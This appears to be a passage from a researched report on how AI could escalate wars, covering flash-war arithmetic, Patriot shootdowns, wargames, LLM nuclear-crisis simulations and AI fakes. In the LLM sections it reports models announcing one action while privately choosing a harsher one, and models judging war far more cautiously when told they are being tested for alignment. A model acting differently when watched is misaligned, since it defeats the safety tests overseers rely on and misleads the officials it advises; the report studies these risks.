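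The analogy with the market crash is strongest in that each program followed its own rule, and together they produced a result that none of their owners wanted. It is weakest on how the crash ended, because the exchange could stop every trader at once. Paul Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe.

### Why the rule matters as much as the speed

A toy model separates the speed of replies from their strength. Suppose the first attack has a force of 1, and each reply's force is a fixed multiple of the force of the attack before it.

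| Strength of each reply compared with the last attack | Force after 10 replies | Force after 40 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6.2 | about 1,470 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 times | 0.11 | almost nothing |

Ten replies take five minutes at 30 seconds each and five hours at 30 minutes each, but the force grows sixfold either way. If leaders need 20 minutes to work out what is happening and order a halt, their order comes before the first reply in the slow exchange but after 40 replies in the fast one.

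Fast replies do not cause escalation if each is weaker than the attack it answers. If every reply uses 0.8 times the force of the previous attack, a fast exchange fades within minutes. Restraint by one side can be enough to end the fighting, but only if it outweighs the other's aggression. If one side replies at 1.2 times and the other at 0.8, the force shrinks by 4% with every pair of replies, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. If one side replies at 1.5 times, the other has to stay below 0.67 for the fighting to die out.

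Several things could make a reply stronger than the attack that prompted it. An army that expects the enemy to intercept some of its missiles will fire extra ones. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, points out that a machine programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack, even if the enemy meant it as an offer to stop. Politics could have the same effect. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine leaders who look tough in negotiations by writing stricter red lines into their drones' software, then look weak if they try to loosen them. The scenario is hypothetical, but it gives a plausible reason why a bad rule might survive after officials have recognised the danger.

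### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and these are among the best-documented cases of a mistaken first shot. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes the first. An American battery tracked a Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, and did not answer the battery's signal. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its settings for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have matched the threat from Iraq.

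The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, killing both airmen. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study, found that American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but crews were not trained to deal with the problem. In a similar mistake in December 2024, an American warship shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait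 Points to the Peril of AI*.

On 24 March 2003, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft and responded by firing a missile, which hit the radar. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange ended there.

These cases are good evidence that automation can help cause a mistaken first shot, but much weaker evidence for a chain reaction, because they involved allies, who have strong reasons to stop. Mistakes between rivals have also ended without a war. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice.

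In Ukraine, self-guiding interceptors already pursue Russian drones that automatically speed up to escape. Each encounter lasts seconds and usually ends when the interceptor hits or misses. The drone's escape attempt does not provoke a further attack. Russia and Ukraine are already at full-scale war, so a clash between two drones can do little to escalate the conflict.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, explores how automated forces might escalate a crisis. Its wargame set a dominant China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all of which had AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published an account of each move.

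China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

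China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

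Yuna Wong, the wargame's lead researcher, had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said of the first deaths that "it was a different game after that". The players had treated uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-stakes targets, and so took steps that led towards a battle involving people.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But humans decided to sink the submarine, which was the turning point, and much of the trouble came from misunderstanding. The sequence resembles the Korean War pattern of missed signals at least as much as a flash war. The players also used their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This is risky, because a weapon whose setting one side regards as a bluff may still fire on the other.

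RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. Japan and the United States were close to the safer arrangement, and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves, so a government that cares most about winning might choose the more dangerous one.

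RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. The outcome of a single game depends heavily on its players, and a more cautious group might have spared the submarine.

Later games have mostly tested other things. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) examined how well autonomous combat vehicles would fight in small battles between American and Russian forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games about how experienced people decide in a crisis when AI is involved. Games in which LLMs play national leaders test AI's advice and decisions, not how weapons interact. A direct test of the flash-war argument would have two teams write response rules separately, run the rules against each other in thousands of simulations, and count how often a small incident escalated.

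### Lost drones and lost crews

The strongest experimental evidence against the flash-war argument comes from *Wargame of Drones*, by MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned the aircraft was a drone, and three learned it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

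All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four teams that lost a drone did, and they instead proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and moving flights away from the border. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew was 1 in 35.

The result fits some real cases. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone."

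Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that the experiment has limits. The players were military officers, not elected leaders, and no opposing team could respond to their plans. Repeated losses might also exhaust a government's patience. Lin-Greenberg said in a talk, reported in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), that governments are tempted to use drones more often because losing one is less serious. The total risk could therefore rise even though each incident is less likely to escalate.

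Lin-Greenberg's findings are compatible with RAND's. In terms of the toy model, people tend to respond with less force to the loss of a machine than to the loss of a crew. But Lin-Greenberg studied people choosing a response. Software that fires at whatever shot at it will not use less force when the loss is only a drone, unless somebody programs it to. Remote-controlled weapons may therefore calm a crisis, while automatic retaliation may make it worse.

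### How war differs from a market

Unlike a trading program, which can buy and sell the same contracts indefinitely, an army eventually runs out of missiles. Suppose an exchange starts with one missile, each reply is 1.2 times as large as the salvo before it, and each side has 100 missiles within range. One side runs out at about the twentieth salvo, after roughly ten minutes if each reply takes 30 seconds, but by then the two sides have fired nearly 190 missiles.

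Weapons also take time to arrive.

| Weapon | Time to travel 100 km |
|---|---|
| Propeller drone at 200 km/h | 30 minutes |
| Jet drone at 500 km/h | 12 minutes |
| Cruise missile at 900 km/h | 7 minutes |
| Supersonic missile at 1 km per second | under 2 minutes |
| Jamming or a cyberattack | almost none |

Propeller drones fly slowly, so officers on opposing sides would usually have time to telephone each other during an exchange if each side waited for a hit before replying. A system that fires back as soon as its radar detects a launch can reply within seconds, and it is more likely to respond to a false alarm.

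Automated defences provide the best historical evidence against the argument. Warships' automatic guns and the Patriot system have been in service for more than 40 years, and many drones and other weapons now have fully automated modes, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes. None is known to have started a flash war. Most of these defences fire at the incoming missile and not at whoever launched it, so a successful interception gives the other side's software no new attack to respond to, and the exchange stops. The record is weaker evidence for the safety of systems that strike back at launchers, ships or bases, because few armed forces have let machines do that on their own.

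Governments also have more reason than traders to stop. A trader who sells early in a crash loses less money, but a state that wins the first five minutes of a war may still face years of fighting. RAND's *AI as Strategist* suggests that leaders may be too arrogant and too uncertain of the outcome to ever hand strategic decisions entirely to AI. It adds that they might be afraid to take back control once events were moving at machine speed.

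### When a flash war would be plausible

A flash war could happen only if both sides automated retaliation as well as defence, under rules that made each reply stronger than the attack that prompted it. Their forces would also have to be close together or armed with fast weapons, and their leaders would have to lack a trusted way to halt both sides at once. These conditions could arise in the Taiwan Strait if China, Taiwan and the United States filled it with uncrewed ships and aircraft that were free to strike back.

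Computer networks already meet some of these conditions. Cyberattacks arrive almost instantly and do not run out of ammunition. Most automated cyberdefence only blocks or isolates an intruder, which ends the exchange, as intercepting a missile does. If companies or armies automated counterattacks instead, two systems could attack each other for hours while their owners slept. Cyberattacks would probably kill people more slowly than missiles do, so governments would have more time to step in.

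An exchange can also grow as it does in the toy model with less automation, over hours instead of minutes, if AI decision-support systems recommend each reply and officers approve it. The officer who approves the tenth reply sees only that it is 20% stronger than the attack it answers.

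## AI advice and forged evidence in a crisis

Commanders and governments have always depended on staff to tell them what has happened so far in an exchange with a rival before they approve the next reply, and staff are beginning to give some of this work to LLMs. An LLM with no control over any weapon could still make a war more likely if it misdescribed a crisis or left out a way to end it.

### How advice shapes a decision

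Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, expect LLMs to help governments by summarising documents, predicting an adversary's moves and recommending actions. They imagine a staff officer at the US military's European command who gives an LLM data about Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

Suppose the Russian troops are only on exercise. The summary might not mention that the same units exercised there a year earlier, because the officer did not supply that report and the LLM cannot detect that it is missing. The LLM might then predict an attack. Because the officer asked how to deter one, the LLM might list options ranging from moving bombers forward to calling up reserves, but not suggest telephoning Moscow. The commander could choose any option on the list, but the officer would already have settled much of the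 decision by making that request.

AI advice can do more harm by omitting a good option than by including a bad one, which a commander can reject. In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers spent most of their first day discussing air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The naval blockade he chose gained support only over the next few days. If an AI system had produced a polished list of strike plans in the first hour, it might have cut that search short, especially if automation bias made tired officials less inclined to question the list.

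American military staff already use LLMs, but there is no public record of what an LLM advised during a real crisis. The evidence comes almost entirely from simulations.

### Payne's nuclear games

Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had LLMs play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, according to Elbaum and Panter, and the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave LLMs and national security experts a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The LLMs could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers.

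In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in longer games. He ran 21 games, with 329 turns in all, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

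| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching threats against cities | All-out nuclear attacks | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The win counts exclude the three games in which a model played against itself. The figures for tactical use seem to include every choice from a limited nuclear strike upwards. Two of the higher choices are threats, so the figures may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Even so, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games.

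No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any of them took, returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced.

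Deadlines changed behaviour sharply, above all for GPT-5.2, which reached tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In one 20-turn game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the 19th ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing and forecast a conventional attack.

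Real crises also have deadlines, such as the 48 hours Austria-Hungary gave Serbia to answer its ultimatum in July 1914. Payne's deadline games also had more alarming stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. This rule caused two of the three all-out attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to all-out attacks. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

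In the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic objected that Payne sometimes describes GPT-5.2 as willing to start an all-out war. The critic added that both games ended at once, so they could not show what happens after a side learns that its attack was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, while no state is known to have fired a nuclear weapon at a rival by accident since 1945.

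### Did the models escalate, or did the rules?

The rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession moved a model towards defeat, and the published rules include no penalty for civilian deaths. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that the rival might launch within hours and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out war in that scenario.

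League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that goals can make a large difference to whether AI models escalate a crisis. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, played by AI models that set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The models avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

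Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for an explanation in the models' training texts instead. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, to deter rivals, but express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

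League and Dawson say they had too few runs to distinguish between these explanations. Payne's results suggest that both the rules and the models matter. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

If goals are the main cause, that is not very reassuring, because governments give their staff goals. An official could tell an LLM to find a way to win a dispute without realising that this changes how risky its advice is.

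### One question, different answers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for single recommendations instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The rest covered arms control, responses to another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and sometimes the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

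In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend restraint, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers, with both extremes coming from Chinese models, and almost all were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

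This looks very different from Payne's results, partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is far below Payne's 64 to 86%, so the rules, the scenarios and the build-up of a long crisis probably explain much of the remaining difference.

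The answers also varied between runs, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once will probably not see that advice, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. An official who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one. A more consistent model is not necessarily more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

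The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when the acting state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of this gap may be justified, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. For China, for example, a quarter of the answers that the researchers studied in detail mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But an official who asked the same model to predict North Korea's next move might get a forecast that leans towards a nuclear threat, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check it against.

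Limiting a model to a fixed list of options can make it look harsher than it is. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the models write their own proposals. On arms control, the models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

### How prompts steer the advice

Small changes in wording can make an LLM's advice much more or less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Its average escalation score was 6.4 per nation. When they asked it to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, the score fell to 2.8 and the model launched no nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random lowered the score to 3.3. They conclude that careful prompting makes calls to restrict LLMs in national security premature. One small model in one game is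 weak evidence for that conclusion, but the results do suggest that officials could remove some of the risk with little effort.

The language of the prompt can have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board game in which a state could guarantee victory by launching a nuclear weapon at a rival that could not retaliate. When the state was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with English prompts and in none with Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when its side was winning, but five other models launched in most runs in every language.

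The language Claude Sonnet reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, it launched in 40% of runs with no instruction about which language to reason in, in 93% when Touchent told it to reason in English, and in 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. Japanese answers often raised the morality of killing millions, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons preserve more of the memory of the victims. An instruction with no apparent bearing on strategy can therefore reverse the recommendation.

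A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, varying the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average rating was 20.7. Adding a sentence that told the models this was a test of their alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3, and all 20 became less willing.

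The sentence also changed which factor affected the models most, from the chance of success (for 17 of the 20) to civilian casualties (for 12). A defence ministry that announced its safety test in the prompt could therefore approve a model that gives its commanders quite different advice from what it gave in the test.

### What the simulations can establish

Few of these studies compare models with people. Lamparth's does, and so does *WGSR-Bench* (2025), in which three groups of people worked out an opponent's thinking better than three LLMs did. The weakest group scored nearly 29 points more than the best model, DeepSeek R1, which is now old. Payne had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is hard to say how much more often these models escalate than officials would in the same game. Human players are also more willing to fire nuclear weapons in a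 game than leaders have been since 1945.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than the three Payne tested. The older results cannot show whether the newer models are more or less cautious.

Panda and Reddie argue that games between LLMs provide evidence about LLMs but very little about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson agree, but think the behaviour of LLMs is still worth studying because leaders will increasingly use AI to help them make decisions. They warn against reading too much reasoning into a model's moves. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

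Simulations are good at revealing what can go wrong. They show that some models will recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons, that the same question can produce opposite advice, and that a model can look restrained in one setting and not in another. The choice of model also matters. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 dilemmas, including one in which a defence minister must accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. In dilemmas with the same structure as the arms-race table above, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the option that was best for both sides together 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time. Speeding up is the better choice for one state considered alone, so Grok's answer is not necessarily a mistake. But two ministries using different models could receive nearly opposite advice on the same question.

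These studies cannot show how often a government with an AI adviser would go to war. Researchers could learn more by giving teams of experienced officials the same crisis and letting half the teams, chosen at random, consult an LLM. They could then compare how many options each team considered, how long it took and whether it chose force. Lin-Greenberg's drone experiment shows that seven teams can be enough to reveal a large effect.

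### Fakes in two recent wars

Forged evidence can also mislead an adviser, whether human or AI. Generative AI lets anyone make a convincing video of a burning ship or a surrendering general in minutes.

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an AI-altered video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets reported it as real. Old footage and video game clips, which took no AI to produce, also circulated widely as scenes from the fighting.

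AI fakes were more common in the 2026 Iran war. *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in two weeks. They drew millions of views. The BBC confirmed that an image of a huge explosion at an American base in Iraq was AI-generated.

One video showed an American aircraft carrier on fire. In mid-March an Iranian military spokesman claimed that Iran had "neutralized" the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. A similar clip, online since at least March, was circulating again in September as footage of a new attack, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026).

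### Has any leader acted on a fake?

There is no public evidence that a leader has ordered an attack because of an AI fake. The best-documented near miss involved fake footage of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln burning. President Trump said that he resolved it by telephone, asking a general why the ship looked as if it was burning down. The general replied that nobody had fired a bullet at it, according to News' *Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated* (2026). This is Trump's own account, but it is plausible that a president would check.

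Leaders have believed forgeries. In May 2025, days after the ceasefire with India, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistani air force the king of the skies. The newspaper had printed no such thing, and Dar appears to have relied on a fake front page that fact-checkers suspected was AI-made. In December 2016 a fake written story that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack on Pakistan led Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, to reply on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel said the report was false, and the exchange went no further.

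Trump could check the video easily because the ship was American. A government can usually find out within minutes whether its own base or carrier is intact. A video of a rival's missiles leaving their shelters, or of a rival's general ordering an attack, is much harder to check because the only people who know the truth are in the rival's government. Smaller states without satellites or good spies would find it harder still.

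A fake can also deceive the public. In a crisis, a false video of murdered prisoners could bring crowds into the streets before officials had disproved it, and leaders who knew it was false might still find it difficult to back down. In March 2022, hackers spread a deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Ukraine had an advantage because the government had already warned people to expect such a video, and Zelensky quickly denied it.

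### When true evidence becomes doubtful

Fakes also let people dismiss real events. Trump said that AI had invented Iran's "kamikaze boats", among other things. But Reuters had confirmed footage of boats loaded with explosives attacking fuel tankers near Basra, where at least one crew member died, according to Republic World's *Trump Accuses Iran of Using AI to Spread Fake Wartime Propaganda*. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave an address to disprove rumours that he was dead, people claimed that it was AI-generated. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit that liars gain from such doubt the "liar's dividend".

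Fakes can reduce how much officials learn from a video. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a rival has attacked a ship, and then a video appears that seems to show the attack.

| | When convincing fakes are rare | When they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a video if the attack happened | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a convincing video if it did not | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the attack happened, given the video | 91% | 17% |

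The numbers are only illustrative. In the second case the officials are right to distrust the video, but they will also distrust a real one. Their distrust could calm a crisis by giving everyone time to check, but it could also make them miss a real warning. If a government dismisses real footage of civilians its own forces have killed, it may not understand why its rival is so angry, and it may cross a red line without realising it.

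An LLM could make forgeries harder to catch. A person watching the video of the carrier might notice that the smoke blows the wrong way or that the ship is the wrong class. An LLM that summarises hundreds of posts may reduce the video to one line about a carrier on fire, and an official who reads only that line cannot check those details. Kanchwala reports that analysts also advise against asking chatbots whether footage is real, because chatbots judge this unreliably. A watermark can identify some AI images, but users can strip out other identifying data, and tools for detecting fake video remain weak. If the summary includes a link and there is time, the official can still trace the line back to the original file and ask who filmed it.

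## Pressure to strike first: nuclear forces and a rival's AI lead

Officials have the least time to check a report when it concerns nuclear missiles in flight. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine off the coast can take less than 15. The pressure this puts on a president depends on how many of the country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. A state with a secure second-strike capability can wait to find out whether the attack is real and still retaliate, while one that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed.

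AI could add to the pressure to strike first by helping a rival find and destroy nuclear forces that used to be safe. A government that fears losing those forces has more reason to attack pre-emptively. Over a longer period, AI could also give a rival such a large lead that a government would rather launch a preventive attack now than be at that rival's mercy later.

### How AI could help find nuclear forces

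An enemy can photograph missile silos from space, so some countries that fear a disarming attack also keep missiles on trucks and in submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could make these missiles easier to find. Drones could watch an area for long periods, and software could combine their video with satellite images, radar and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow a launcher in near real time. The software would match sources in much the same way as Maven, so a wrong match could again produce a target that does not exist.

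Sensors could listen for submarines in narrow waters such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Software could help predict where to search and pick out faint sounds from background noise. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean set out to collect ocean data for this purpose and to train software that tracks better than people do.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that AI-guided weapons could also attack nuclear forces or the systems that command them. Ukraine did something similar on 1 June 2025, when it used 117 small drones, hidden in lorries, to attack Russian air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated about 20. Russia responded with missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities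 but did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine's attack left Russia's silos, submarines and mobile launchers intact, so Russia could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. A country that relied on a few bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons might have reacted differently.

### Why a disarming strike is so hard

Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and the attacker's chance of destroying one does not depend on what happens to the others.

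| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.7% | 94% | 0.06 |

Even at 99%, there is an 18% chance that at least one launcher survives, and a single missile can carry several nuclear warheads.

To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to find it, strike before it drives away and hit it hard enough. If a rival has 20 launchers and each step works 95% of the time, the attacker destroys any one launcher 86% of the time but all 20 only about 5% of the time. Perfect detection would raise the chance of destroying all 20 to just 13%, because the other two steps would each still fail 5% of the time.

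Horowitz stresses the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it. A launcher moving at 40 km/h can be 20 km away after 30 minutes, so the attacker has to cover about 1,250 square kilometres. If the weapon arrives in five minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometres. Fast weapons based nearby may therefore threaten launchers more than better software does.

Decoys add to the difficulty. Suppose the state mixes 80 dummies with its 20 real launchers, and a vision model recognises each real one 95% of the time. The chance that it mistakes at least one real launcher for a dummy is 64%. An attacker unwilling to take that risk has to hit all 100.

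Submarines are harder still to find, because radio barely travels through seawater and underwater drones have little power. If each sensor can detect a submarine 5 km away, a line of 100 could cover a gap 1,000 km wide, but covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take more than 12,000. Even at 10 km/h, a submarine detected in the gap could be more than 1,500 km away a week later. But Britain normally has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol for an enemy to find.

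RAND analyst Edward Geist argues that better sensors will not remove the attacker's doubts, because forces will keep escaping detection through movement, ambiguity and complicated terrain, according to *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name. The "fog of war machines" in RAND's study of future warfare are also Geist's idea. An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike against the real enemy, so it would have to risk its own cities by relying on software that had never been used in such a strike.

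These calculations assume that launchers survive or fail independently. An attacker who broke into the command network might disable all of them at once, and AI is already better at intrusion than at finding submarines. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

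An attacker would probably hold back unless it was nearly certain of success, but a defender might consider even a 12% chance of losing every launcher intolerable. The defender might respond by sending its launchers into the field, putting them on alert or letting local commanders fire them. The rival would see these steps and might take them for preparations to attack.

### What an alarm means

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over ten million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

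| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

The same alarm can be almost certainly false on a quiet day and almost certainly true in a severe crisis. If leaders believe the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, an alarm will make them 99% sure of an attack that is only 50% likely. Crises can also make false alarms more common, because rivals fly more aircraft, hold exercises and jam each other's sensors. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 day in 100, an alarm would be real only half the time, even with a 1 in 100 chance of attack.

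On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched missiles. US-Soviet relations were very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

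Petrov later explained that the system had reported only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose the chance of attack that day was 1 in 1,000, which would make an alarm 91% likely to be real. If only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, that likelihood drops to 9%. It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, though many accounts say he did. His superiors might also have doubted the report, which Soviet ground radars never confirmed.

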